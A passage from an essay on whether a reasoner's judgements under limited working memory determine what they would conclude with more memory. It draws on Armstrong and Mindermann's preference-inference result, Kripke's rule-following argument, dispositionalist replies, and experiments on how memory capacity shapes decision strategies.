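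Hahn and colleagues timed 100 English speakers as they read such sentences word by word. After an embedded clause, people reached the final verb about 166 milliseconds faster when the sentence began with "fact" than when it began with "report". A reader with perfect memory would not be expected to show this difference. Their model reproduced it when it kept an average of ten earlier words. With about 17 or more, the model behaved much like a reader with perfect memory, and with four or fewer, the choice of noun made almost no difference. So extra memory changes which sentences are hard as well as how hard they are. Hahn and colleagues can still calculate how the model would read with more memory, because they specified the reader's knowledge of English separately from the forgetting. But with perfect memory, the model would no longer need to guess lost words, which is a large part of how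 it reads.

*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (2020) reviews several other theories of where the limit lies. Some researchers hold that people run out of a mental resource, others that similar words interfere with each other when people try to retrieve them, and others that people are unprepared for structures they rarely meet. More memory would help if people run out of a resource. It might do little about interference, and it would do nothing for someone who fails through lack of experience.

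### Two readers who always agree

The same problem arises for the witness statements, where nobody has written down the reader's rules. Suppose ten pieces of evidence bear on whether the account of the fire is credible. Each has a weight, positive if it supports the account and negative if it counts against it. The four most striking are the speeding van (+3), a smell of petrol (+2), an overheard threat (+2) and a witness who changed their story (−1). The other six are dull remarks, like the one about the neighbour, which suggest that witnesses had been talking to each other. Each has a weight of −2.

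Reader A adds up the weights of all the items they have in mind, but can hold only four, and striking items push out dull ones. Reader B can hold any number of items but considers dull evidence worthless, so B adds up only the four most striking items. Both get 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 6 and find the account credible. They will agree about every other file too, because in each file they both add up the same four weights.

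If both have unlimited memory, A also counts the six dull remarks, gets 6 − 12 = −6, and rejects the account. B still gets 6 and accepts it. With capacity m, A's total is the combined weight of the m most striking items, while B's is the combined weight of the four most striking whenever m is at least 4. The totals can differ for any m above 4, but they are equal for every file when m is 4, so an actual reader's verdicts fit both descriptions, however many we collect.

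Miller and Chomsky's test would be to give both readers paper. A could then go through the file item by item, keeping a running total, and would reject the account. B would write down four items and accept it. The test works here because each item has a fixed weight, whatever else is in the file. In a real file, thirty reports of the van count for a lot or very little depending on the remark about the neighbour, so nobody can give each report its final weight on first reading. Paper might also change a reader's method, because a written list gives dull remarks as much space as striking ones. A reader like B who saw six dull remarks in a column might begin to count them.

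### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we cannot work out what people want from what they do by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Choosing between explanations of a reader's verdicts is a related problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then p and R explain the behaviour when p(R) = π.

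Even an observer who knows π completely can't work out R, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates p and R. Any program that generates an explanation of the behaviour needs only a short addition to calculate π, by applying p to R, and a few more lines to turn π into an absurd explanation. For example, the person might want nothing and have a planner that simply contains π. They might also be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, or be perfectly irrational and want the reverse. Each of these explanations therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one that explains the behaviour.

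Reversing a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour gives another that is about as simple. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, so a person who wants R and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and pursues it very badly.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the few extra operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the exact size of every bias. For instance, it would have to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

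The theorem is about preferences and planning, and only part of it extends to methods and limits. We can always explain a reader's verdicts by saying that the reader's method is to reach exactly those verdicts and that they have no limit. Simplicity does not rule this out, because "do what someone with A's rule and room for four items would do" is itself a method and takes barely longer to describe than A. But a planner can turn any preferences into any behaviour, while a shortage of memory can have only some effects. It can make a clerk forget to carry a digit, but it can't make someone who never learned to add get every sum right. If we require that a limit only take abilities away, we can rule out many absurd explanations, and there is no obvious counterpart to the person who wants the opposite of everything they pursue. We still can't choose between A and B, because ignoring dull evidence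 could be either a failure or a policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The observer can't learn these from observation alone, though people rely on them whenever they judge each other. For the file, we might assume that ignoring relevant evidence is always a mistake, which would make the reader an A. We could also ask the reader, but people's judgements of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

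### Errors, timing and the brain

Evidence besides the verdicts could distinguish A from B. If readers had to remember a phone number while they worked, A would have less room for the file and might change their verdict, while B would be unaffected. A might also occasionally forget a striking item and remember a dull one. Reading times could help too. If A weighs every remark on first reading it, A should slow down for remarks that matter, even dull ones, while B only has to notice that they are dull.

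Evidence of this kind would rule out B as described, since no human has unlimited memory. But it would not rule out a reader with both A's limit and B's policy, so it doesn't show what a person would do without the limit. Years of being able to hold only four things might have taught this reader to look for four good items and stop. They would struggle with the phone number just as A does, but they would still give B's verdict if the limit disappeared.

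Looking inside the brain might work better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the stronger one. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would be trusting that the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain doesn't have named variables.

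In the reader's case, researchers would have to distinguish brain activity involved in weighing a remark from activity involved only in registering it. If they found that dull remarks first shift the reader towards a verdict and then lose their influence as new items arrive, that would favour A. This finding would be strong evidence about the actual reader, but Kripke doubted that facts about an actual brain could settle what an enlarged one would do.

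### A memory that designers can extend after learning

This difficulty is easier to avoid in an artificial system, because its designers can separate the method from the memory from the start. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) describes such a system, modelled on the brain's system for spatial memory. It has a controller, a small neural network that learns from examples, and several "clocks", each made of rings that turn together. At every step, the system stores a record under the clocks' current positions. The controller can retrieve what was stored when a clock was last in its current position, but it cannot access the position itself.

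To reverse a string of symbols, the controller moves a clock forward one step for each symbol it receives, then moves it back one step at a time, outputting the symbol stored at each position. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions take 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps to all return to their starting positions at the same time, and this number determines how far back the system can retrieve symbols.

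Since the controller never uses the position itself, He and Wu could replace the rings after training. Controllers trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed strings of a million symbols without error when given rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions. He and Wu also prove that, for any input within the range of its rings, the system does exactly what the same controller would do with unlimited clocks. J_m(x), where m is the range, therefore has the same value for every m large enough for x. Failures beyond that range are also predictable. With a range of 60 and a random string of 500 binary digits, the system should get the first 60 answers right and half of the other 440 by chance, for a score of 56%.

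A learner that stores each symbol under a position number has no such guarantee. If its training stopped at 40 symbols, it has never encountered position 41, and another learner could match it on every training string but behave differently at position 41. These two learners are in the same situation as A and B.

A larger memory also preserves any mistakes in the rule. He and Wu found that controllers trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols learned rules that worked on the training sums but failed on some longer ones. Controllers trained on up to twenty symbols did much better, correctly adding between 99.2% and 100% of pairs of hundred-digit binary numbers.

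The memory that He and Wu extended is closer to long-term memory than to working memory. In their account of the brain, it corresponds to a system in the hippocampus that stores and finds records of past moments. The controller, which stays the same size, corresponds to a circuit in the prefrontal cortex that holds a few pending items, so it is the part closest to working memory. They argue that a controller with spare capacity can learn worse rules, because it can hold short examples whole instead of finding a procedure that works at any length. Their result therefore supports giving the reader an excellent system for storing and finding records more than it supports giving them a larger working memory.

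### When the separation works

For long addition and for reversing a string, we can separate the method from the limit because the method consists of explicit steps, each step fits within the reasoner's actual capacity, and the memory store returns what was put into it without altering the steps. If the steps aren't explicit, we can't tell A from B. If a step exceeds the reasoner's capacity, there is no successful performance to extend. For example, people did no better than chance at interpreting an interaction among five variables, so their answers don't show how they would interpret it with more working memory. If the store changes the steps, a person with a larger store is using a different method.

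Checking the order of events in the 400 statements meets all these conditions. The reader lists every claim that one event came before another. They look for an event that no claim on the list places after another event, cross it out along with every claim that mentions it, and repeat. If they can cross out every event, the claims about timing are consistent. The statements place the van, the alarm and the power cut each after one of the others, so the reader can't cross out any of them and has found the contradiction. The reader only has to think about one event at a time, however long the list is.

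Judging credibility only partly meets the conditions. The reader can go through the file and list everyone who knew the neighbour, one name at a time. But they probably have no explicit rule for how much weight to give thirty reports of the van when twenty of the witnesses are on that list and several of the reports mention a tail light the neighbour never saw. The list may also affect the answer. Seeing twenty names under the heading "may have heard it from the neighbour" could make the reader much more suspicious than finding the same facts scattered through 400 statements, even if they could remember every statement.

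## Kripke's argument that an enlarged brain's answers are indeterminate

Saul Kripke doubted that even someone's grasp of addition settles what they would answer with a larger brain. He makes the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. Judging 400 witness statements lacks the explicit steps of addition, so if Kripke is right, the way someone judges evidence probably doesn't settle what they would conclude from the statements with a larger brain either.

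### Plus, quus and skaddition

Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier answers fit both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum, and doesn't question the person's memory or arithmetic. The sceptic asks for a fact about the person that makes it true that they meant plus.

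One reply, called semantic dispositionalism, appeals to dispositions, the ways a thing would behave in various circumstances. A glass that has never broken can be fragile, because it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked for 68 + 57 earlier, so they meant plus.

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too large for the person to grasp. Asked to add two of these, they may give no answer, or die of old age before the question is finished. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* calls a function "skaddition" if it matches addition for every pair of numbers the person can handle and differs from it beyond those pairs. The dispositions of someone who would add all the pairs they can handle correctly fit both functions equally well.

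The defender replies that the person would also give the sum of the larger numbers if they had a big enough brain and lived long enough. Kripke objects that neither way of describing this enlarged person helps the defender. If we describe the change physically, as extra brain matter and a longer life, we have no idea what would happen. The person might go insane, or might start giving answers that fit skaddition. "Surely such speculation should be left to science fiction writers and futurologists," Kripke writes. If we instead describe the person as able to carry out their intentions, they will give the sum if they intended addition and the skaddition answer if they intended skaddition. We can then predict their answer only if we already know which function they meant, which is the fact the defender had to supply.

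Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, points out a gap in this argument. Kripke never proves that every non-physical description of the ideal conditions is circular. He says only that "a little experimentation" will show that the search for a better one is futile.

The physical description raises two problems, which Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, calls the ignorance problem and the multiplicity problem. The ignorance problem is that nobody knows what a person with an enlarged brain would do. The multiplicity problem is that there are many ways to enlarge a person's brain, and the only reason to prefer one that produces sums is that we already believe the person means addition. Only the multiplicity problem threatens the claim that there is an answer, because under the supervaluation test no answer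 is determinate if equally reasonable enlargements lead to different answers.

### Granting what the words mean

Kripke asks what gives a person's words their meaning, but we can take that meaning for granted when we ask what the reader of the 400 statements would conclude. For the consistency question, this removes the circularity. If the reader intends to find out whether the statements are consistent, and has the means to do so, they will get the right answer. Kripke himself calls the corresponding claim about addition "true enough".

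Granting what a reader means by "credible" settles much less, because two readers can mean the same thing by the word and still disagree about how much thirty matching reports prove. We would have to add that the reader intends to weigh the evidence in their usual way. Kripke's question then becomes what makes one way of weighing 400 statements the reader's usual way. The reader has never weighed more than a handful of items at once, and their past verdicts, like those of readers A and B, fit more than one policy.

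The physical description applies to the reader much as it does to Kripke's adder. Extra brain tissue might leave the reader convinced that all the witnesses are lying. If J_m(x) is whatever the enlarged reader would conclude, then that verdict counts as J_m(x), and it might even be determinate. But we would learn from it only about the effects of brain tissue, and nothing about the reader's standards of evidence.

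John Heil and C. B. Martin tried to avoid appealing to an enlarged brain. On their view, a person already has a disposition to add any two numbers, and the person's limits only keep it from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Handfield and Bird reply in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that at least some of these limits are intrinsic to the person and fairly permanent. Removing the packing doesn't change the glass. But a memory with room for four chunks is more like the material of the glass, and a glass that resists breaking because of its material isn't fragile.

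### Fodor's idealised law

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Kripke was asking for too much. Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, sets out Fodor's claim that if we had unbounded memory then, other things being equal, we could compute the sum of any two numbers. Fodor compares this with laws about gases whose molecules are perfectly elastic. Molecules could be perfectly elastic only in a world without electrical forces, and nobody knows what such a world would be like, but scientists still accept the laws. A law only has to state one consequence of its "if" clause, not all of them. So Fodor doesn't need to know whether people with unbounded memory would also be happy, or sane in other respects.

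Martin Kusch objected that the ideal gas law has three advantages over Fodor's law. The gas law belongs to an established theory, experimenters can approximate its predictions, and physicists can make it more accurate by adding factors it leaves out, such as the attraction between molecules. No experiment could come close to testing people on every sum, because some numbers are far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

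Kowalenko answers that scientists often discover a law before the theory it belongs to, and that adding realistic detail doesn't always improve a prediction. He borrows an example from Ronald Laymon in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first 99 have equal strength and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers them one at a time will calculate a total that alternates between one unit and zero, and will get the right total only after finding the last force. Kowalenko thinks some idealisations are meant to isolate one of the processes at work, even if this makes predictions worse, and that Fodor's law isolates the ability to add from the memory limits that interfere with it.

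That requires the ability to add to be separate from memory. Kowalenko cites a study by Rivera and colleagues in which older participants did mental arithmetic faster than younger ones but no more accurately. He concludes that children are slower because their working memory is less efficient, not because they understand arithmetic less well. In this case, improving working memory makes people faster at arithmetic. One might have suspected otherwise, since changing one part of a system can break the rest, as making a car's spark plugs a million degrees hot would melt the engine instead of making the car faster.

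This is reasonable evidence for a separation within the normal human range. But the difference between a child's memory and an adult's is much smaller than the difference between room for four chunks and room for 400 statements. Kusch doubts that a person's disposition to add would survive in a brain the size of the universe. Kowalenko replies that nobody needs to know whether it would, because Fodor's law only describes what the ability to add contributes. That may be enough for a theory of meaning, but it is not enough to predict what the enlarged person would say, because the law applies only if other things are equal, and they would not be if the extra memory damaged the ability to add.

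For judgments of credibility, we would also need a law to idealise. Fodor can say that the ability to add produces the sum, but to say what a reader's ability to weigh testimony produces without interference, we would have to choose between descriptions like A and B.

### One column at a time

Other replies use only what the actual person can do. Simon Blackburn's *The individual strikes back* (1984) appeals to "extended dispositions". He counts the answer a person would accept if they repeated procedures they are already disposed to use, even if they are not disposed to repeat them often enough to reach it. Neil Tennant similarly proposes showing the person any stretch of a long addition and asking whether it is correct.

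Jared Warren developed this idea by distinguishing three kinds of disposition, as *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains. A person has a simple disposition to answer an easy sum directly. They have a complex disposition to answer 3,997 when asked for 1,091 + 2,906, because they would get there by adding each column in turn. If the numbers are so long that the person would die before finishing, the person has neither disposition. But for each column, they are still disposed to add the two digits and the carry correctly. These linked dispositions would together produce the sum, so Warren says the person has a composite disposition to give it.

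This avoids both sides of Kripke's dilemma, because nobody has to imagine a larger brain and the description of each step doesn't mention an intention to add. Turing's clerk, who follows a fixed method with a growing supply of paper, is another example.

Podlaskowski raises two objections, the first of which concerns the order of the steps. Someone with almost no working memory and wandering attention might be able to add any single column but lose their place among ten. An ordinary person faced with a trillion columns is in a similar position, so it is doubtful that they are disposed to take all the steps in the right order. Using paper seems to remove much of this difficulty, because the person can mark the current column, and moving the mark one place to the left is another small step they can already take.

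Podlaskowski's other objection is harder to answer. Some rules apply to inputs that nobody can split into manageable parts. For example, a rule of logic lets a person infer "p" from "p and q". The rule still applies if p is a sentence too long to read in a lifetime, but no step is small enough for a person to take. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a reader can judge the thirty reports of the van only by considering them all together with the remark about the neighbour.

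Podlaskowski recommends repairing the stepwise reply by using abstraction instead of idealisation. An idealised model of a pendulum might falsely treat the hanging weight as having no width. An abstract model might leave out the pendulum's temperature, which doesn't affect the swing. A model could give a person's memory many false values, but there is only one way to leave memory out. So abstraction avoids the multiplicity problem, as long as memory capacity is irrelevant to the person's competence.

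This works for long addition, because the rule for each column doesn't depend on how much the person can hold in memory. It doesn't work for reader A, whose rule is to add up the weights of all the items they have in mind. If we don't specify the size of A's memory, nothing determines which items those are. Replacing "all the items they have in mind" with "all the items in the file" would change A's rule, not just leave out the memory limit. Podlaskowski considers a related worry, that in a neural network the connections that store information also process it, so we can't leave out the limits on memory and keep the rest. He relies on Kowalenko's survey of mental arithmetic to show that human brains are different, but this again supports separating memory limits from processing only for sums, not for testimony.

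### Which dispositions count

People make mistakes even with single digits, so a defender of the stepwise reply also has to say which of a person's dispositions count. Suppose someone makes a mistake in one column out of every thousand, on average. They have a 37% chance of adding two thousand-digit numbers correctly, and a chance below 1 in 20,000 with ten-thousand-digit numbers. They would almost certainly get a very long sum wrong, so an accurate prediction of what they would write would be a wrong answer.

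Warren deals with this by counting only what the person would do in normal conditions, where nothing interferes with their thinking. They must give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations and tend to keep giving it when they check. On this account, the composite disposition gives the correct sum, but it now describes what follows from the person's usual way of taking each step, rather than what anyone would say after working through all the columns.

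Guardo asks why these dispositions should determine what a person means. The same person is also disposed to give wrong answers when drunk or exhausted. If Warren says the sober dispositions count because they give the right answers, he assumes the standard of rightness he was supposed to explain. Guardo argues that Warren has shown only that if these dispositions determine meaning, people mean addition by "+".

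Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that Warren's conditions don't even exclude all the strange rules. One such rule requires the quus answer on prime-numbered attempts and the sum on all others. A person who always gives the sum breaks this rule on 25 of their first 100 attempts and 168 of their first 1,000. The proportion keeps falling toward zero, so the person passes Warren's test of repeated checking for this rule as well as for addition.

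Berg notes that in 2023 Guardo made a more general argument about timing. A function could give the sum until now and 5 from now on. Even if people had already answered every possible addition problem, their answers would fit both this function and addition. If a disposition to answer 125 includes no reference to time, it can't distinguish between the two. If it does refer to time, for example as a disposition to answer 125 on one's fiftieth birthday, then the person must represent that day, and the sceptic can ask what makes the representation refer to that day and not another, which is the original problem again.

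These objections are serious for a theory of meaning but less serious for J_m(x). J_m(x) concerns the verdict a person would reach on one occasion, so it doesn't matter that their dispositions also fit a rule that changes later. Once we grant that the reader means consistency by "consistent", we can also count the steps that correctly test for it without arguing in a circle.

Credibility is different because we can't identify the reader's real standards by asking which ones are correct. Berg gives examples of words that people apply without a procedure, such as "elm". Someone who can't distinguish elms from beeches might call both "elms". Their dispositions suggest that they mean "elm or beech", but they may know that these are different trees and agree that they have been making mistakes. Similarly, a reader might always count a repeated rumour as if each witness had independent evidence.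 This could be a mistake by the reader's own standards, or it could be their standard, and their dispositions don't determine which.

*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* suggests that for words without a procedure, such as "horse", the relevant experts decide what the word applies to, and nothing settles this before they decide. If the same is true of "credible", there may be no answer to whether the account of the fire is credible until someone judges the whole file, which nobody is capable of doing.

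### Applying the stepwise reply to the witness statements

The stepwise reply works well for checking consistency, even when the reader could never finish. Suppose the 400 statements depend on 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gate was open and whether the alarm worked. If the reader can work out whether each statement would be true under any given combination of facts, they can test the combinations one at a time, looking for one that makes every statement true. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many to test in a lifetime, but the reader is able to do each step, and a written list shows which combination comes next. The reader therefore has a composite disposition to reach the correct verdict, and we can establish this without knowing how extra brain tissue would affect them.

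Under Warren's definition, a reader can have one composite disposition to believe an account and another to reject it. Suppose the reader would believe the account if at least fifteen independent witnesses supported it. The reader could go through the thirty reports of the van in turn and count each one unless the witness admits to repeating a rumour. If no witness admits it, the total is thirty and the reader believes the account. The reader could instead start by listing the witnesses who knew the neighbour. If there are twenty, the reader counts them as one source, adds the other ten, and gets eleven, which is too few. The reader might be willing to take every step in either procedure, and would then have both dispositions.

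There are different procedures for addition too. A clerk can add the columns from right to left, or from left to right and correct the earlier digits when a carry appears. Both procedures give the same sum. But different procedures for weighing testimony aren't guaranteed to reach the same conclusion.

If the reader could choose between the procedures, they would probably prefer the second because it avoids counting one rumour twenty times. But several of the twenty witnesses mention the broken tail light, which the neighbour never saw. The reader must then decide whether those witnesses count separately, whether they might have heard about it from each other, and whether the detail makes the rest of their evidence more believable. Each answer depends on the others and on statements elsewhere in the file. Unless the reader already has a way to divide that judgement into smaller ones, they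 have no simple dispositions from which to build the verdict.

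## How memory capacity affects the way people reason: the experiments

Experiments can help show whether a reader with more memory would still judge testimony the same way. If people with more working memory use the same methods as everyone else but make fewer slips, an ordinary reader's verdicts, with the slips corrected, would be a fair guide to J_m(x) for larger m. If they use different methods, we would learn little about J_m(x) from correcting the slips.

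### Why more capacity might change the method

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists can explain much of human thinking by assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources. On this assumption, a person doesn't use the most accurate strategy they can. They use the one with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of the thinking it takes. The chosen strategy h* is

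h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] ), over all strategies h in H_B.

H_B is the set of strategies that the person's brain B can carry out, and "argmax" means the strategy in that set that makes the expression in brackets largest. u(result) is the value of the resulting judgement, and E is the average the person can expect in their situation. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes (t), the mental resources it uses (ρ), and what those resources would be worth for other purposes (λ).

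In this formula, a larger working memory adds strategies to H_B and can reduce the effort that existing strategies take. Suppose the reader of the 400 statements values a correct verdict on credibility at 100 points. They could reduce each statement to a phrase and ask whether the phrases make a coherent story. If that is right 70% of the time and takes 10 points of effort, its net value is 60 points. They could instead compare every report of the van with everything in the file about who had talked to whom. Suppose that is right 90% of the time. The less the reader can hold in memory, the more often they have to go back to the file, so let the effort be 180/m points.

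With room for four chunks, the comparison has a net value of 45 points after a 45-point deduction. With five chunks, its net value is 54. The reader relies on the story in both cases. The two strategies tie at six chunks, and at seven the comparison is worth about 64, so the reader switches to it. An experimenter who compared readers with four and five chunks would see no difference in method and might wrongly conclude that capacity doesn't affect it.

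Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed when they work out the best strategy, and note that a large enough change in those limits may mean redoing the analysis. Their theory therefore gives a reason to expect that a person whose working memory was enlarged would reason differently, though not necessarily right away. They think evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly worked out the best strategies in advance, leaving people with simple rules suited to the memory they have, so people don't work out the best strategy anew for each decision.

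They also think it is too early to know how closely people approach this ideal. In one kind of experiment they review, people watch moving dots and report whether more are going left or right. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should collect before answering to earn the most points per second, and people tend to collect too much.

### Simplifying when there are more options

Experimenters can't temporarily increase a person's working memory, but they can easily give the person more to consider. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) reviews experiments in which people chose between options that differed in several features. With two options, people usually weighed the good points of each against its bad points. With many, they tended to reject any option that did badly on an important feature, without checking whether something else made up for it. This held for 17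 of the 18 participants in an experiment that Payne published in 1976, and for 14 of 25 in a 1978 experiment by Payne and Braunstein. Adding features instead of options had much less effect, and the 1976 experiment found no sign that it changed people's strategies.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked whether switching strategy in this way makes sense. They measured the effort of ten strategies by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. The most thorough strategy multiplies the value of each feature by the feature's importance and adds up the results for each option. With ten options and eight features, that takes 80 multiplications, while finding the best option on the most important feature takes nine comparisons. In computer simulations, some simple strategies came close to the accuracy of the thorough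 one for much less effort, though none did well on every kind of problem. When time was short, several of them were more accurate than the thorough strategy, which would often have been unfinished when time ran out. Payne and colleagues then tracked how people gathered information in two experiments, and found that people adapted to the problem in much the way that had worked well in the simulations.

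If people simplify because a problem is too much for them, a larger memory should make them simplify less. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, dispute part of this explanation. In an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, people played a stock market game in which they chose between imaginary companies on the basis of a few facts about each. Half of them also had to count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits. The payoffs slightly favoured the simple rule of finding the most reliable fact on which the companies differed and ignoring the rest. Only 26% of the players who had to count used this rule, compared with 60% of the others, even though the rule seems to need less thought.

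Bröder and Newell conclude that combining several facts was hardly more demanding than using one. Working out which strategy worked better was demanding, and the distracted players had less capacity left for it. This fits Bröder's earlier finding that people who used the simple rule in games that rewarded it were slightly more intelligent than those who didn't.

In another experiment, people had to remember the evidence, and distraction had the opposite effect and made them rely more on the simple rule. Participants memorised details about the suspects in an imaginary crime, such as their clothing. They then learned what witnesses had reported, and judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Bröder and Newell put the result down to the effort of retrieving facts from memory, which encourages people to stop once they find one that decides the matter.

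The crime experiment is closer to the position of someone with 400 statements, most of which are out of sight at any moment. It gives some support to the idea that a reader with more memory would use more of the evidence. But the stock market game shows that spare capacity doesn't always lead people to do so, and neither experiment involved much evidence. The experiments in the review used at most three options and six facts about each, and Bröder and Newell accept that combining facts may become a serious burden in much more complicated problems.

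They also found that people are slow to abandon a strategy that has worked. When the payoffs in the stock market game changed after 80 decisions, most players kept their old strategy, and a hint that something had changed barely helped. Players who had been combining all the facts were even more reluctant to change than those who had been using only one. Similarly, a reader who has spent twenty years shortening statements to phrases might keep doing so long after it stopped being necessary.

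These people may also not have been changing strategy at all. Perhaps everyone collects evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Someone who needs only a little evidence would then seem to use a simple rule, and someone who needs a lot would seem to add everything up. According to Bröder and Newell, the existing data can't be used to tell which description is right. If everyone does use the same procedure, a person with more memory might keep using it but need more evidence before deciding. We would still need to know how much more, and the size of their memory doesn't determine that.

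### Memorising and looking

Experimenters can also change how easily people can look things up. In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks* (1995), Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks. Although the participants could easily have remembered a few blocks at a time, they often looked at the pattern twice for a single block, once before picking up a block of the right colour and again before putting it in place. When the researchers moved the pattern further away, so that looking back took a larger movement, people looked less often and remembered more.

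*The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims, Fu and Schoelles, 2006) argues that people use whatever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time, even when the difference is a fraction of a second. It rejects the explanation that people avoid using working memory whenever they can. Gray and colleagues covered the pattern and varied the time and effort it took to uncover it. When uncovering it took more time and effort, people did so less often and memorised more each time.

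On either explanation, people often leave some of their working memory unused. Someone with room for 400 statements and the file open in front of them might keep looking up each statement as they needed it. These experiments also bear on whether to give the reader more slots or instant lookup. The participants' capacity stayed the same throughout, but faster access led them to keep less in mind. Instant lookup could therefore make the reader less likely to have the remark about the neighbour in mind when they come to the thirtieth report of the van.

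### Small samples

A small working memory might change people's conclusions just by leaving them with less evidence. Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997), in *Through a Narrow Window*, tested whether people with less working memory see stronger correlations. In the task, as described in Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp's *Memory-Related Differences in a Correlation Detection Task in ACT-R*, people saw a series of envelopes in two colours and guessed each time which of two objects was inside. In an experiment with 112 people, those with lower capacity perceived the correlation between colour and contents as stronger and predicted the contents more accurately. In a second experiment, with 144 people, Kareev and colleagues set the sample sizes themselves, and smaller samples had the same two effects.

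Small samples usually exaggerate a strong correlation. Suppose 80% of red envelopes contain a coin but only 20% of green ones do, a gap of 60 percentage points. Someone who remembers three envelopes of each colour will see a gap of more than 60 points 66% of the time. Someone who remembers thirty of each will see too large a gap 45% of the time and too small a gap 42% of the time. The small samples are still right on average, because those that understate the gap are further off than those that exaggerate it. But most people who rely on them will think the correlation is stronger than it is. *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* extends the argument to samples of about seven, assuming that working memory limits people to that many.

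Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson criticised this argument in 2005. According to Kareev's reply, *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), they objected that the analysis considered only cases where a correlation existed, and ignored how likely a correlation is once someone thinks they have seen one. For example, if half the envelopes of each colour contained a coin, someone who remembered three of each would still find red ahead by at least two-thirds 11% of the time. Someone who remembered thirty of each would almost never make that mistake. Kareev answered that the original conclusion holds when one weighs the gains and losses from every outcome, and that larger samples seem better only if one overlooks the difference between weak and strong correlations.

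In the envelope example, the better sample size depends on how large a gap people need to see before they act on it. If they wait for a gap of at least two-thirds, they detect the real correlation 66% of the time with small samples and only 32% with large ones. If a gap of a half is enough, the rate with small samples is still 66%, but with large samples it rises to 87%, with almost no false alarms. So a person with a larger memory can do better if they learn to act on smaller gaps, but can do worse if they keep the standard that suited a small memory.

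Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, doubted that people with less memory see stronger correlations, and suggested instead that they make simpler predictions, which can be more accurate. For example, if 80% of red envelopes contain a coin, someone who guesses "coin" for every red envelope will be right 80% of the time. Someone who guesses "coin" for only 80% of them, to match that frequency, will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

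Gaissmaier and colleagues compared the explanations using computer models of people whose environment changes partway through the task. In the models, seeing an exaggerated correlation helped detect the change, while making simple predictions worsened performance after it. In two experiments, people with less memory did better before the change and worse afterwards, which fits the second explanation. However, the pattern appeared only in men, which neither explanation predicts.

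For understanding how a person with unlimited working memory would reason, the dispute between Kareev and Gaissmaier matters more than who guesses better. People with more memory apply the same method to more evidence if Kareev is right, but use a different method if Gaissmaier is. The accuracy scores from 1997 are compatible with both accounts, so we can't tell from a difference in performance whether people with more and less memory reason in the same way.

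### Learning to sort things into categories

In *Individual differences in category learning*, DeCaro, Thomas and Beilock (2008) had people learn to sort figures into categories by trial and error. In some problems, an easily stated rule separated the categories. In others, the right answer depended on a combination of features that was hard to put into words. People with more working memory learned the easily stated rules faster but the combinations more slowly. The researchers suggested that people with more working memory keep testing complicated rules, while people with less soon give up on rules and learn the combinations by a more automatic process.

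Ian Tharp and Alan Pickering found a flaw in this experiment. The experimenters had counted eight correct answers in a row as success, but simple rules could sort the figures in the combination problems correctly about 75% of the time. If each answer is independent, someone who is right 75% of the time has a 10% chance of getting any particular eight in a row right, and a 1% chance for sixteen. So the people with less memory might have reached eight in a row without learning the combination.

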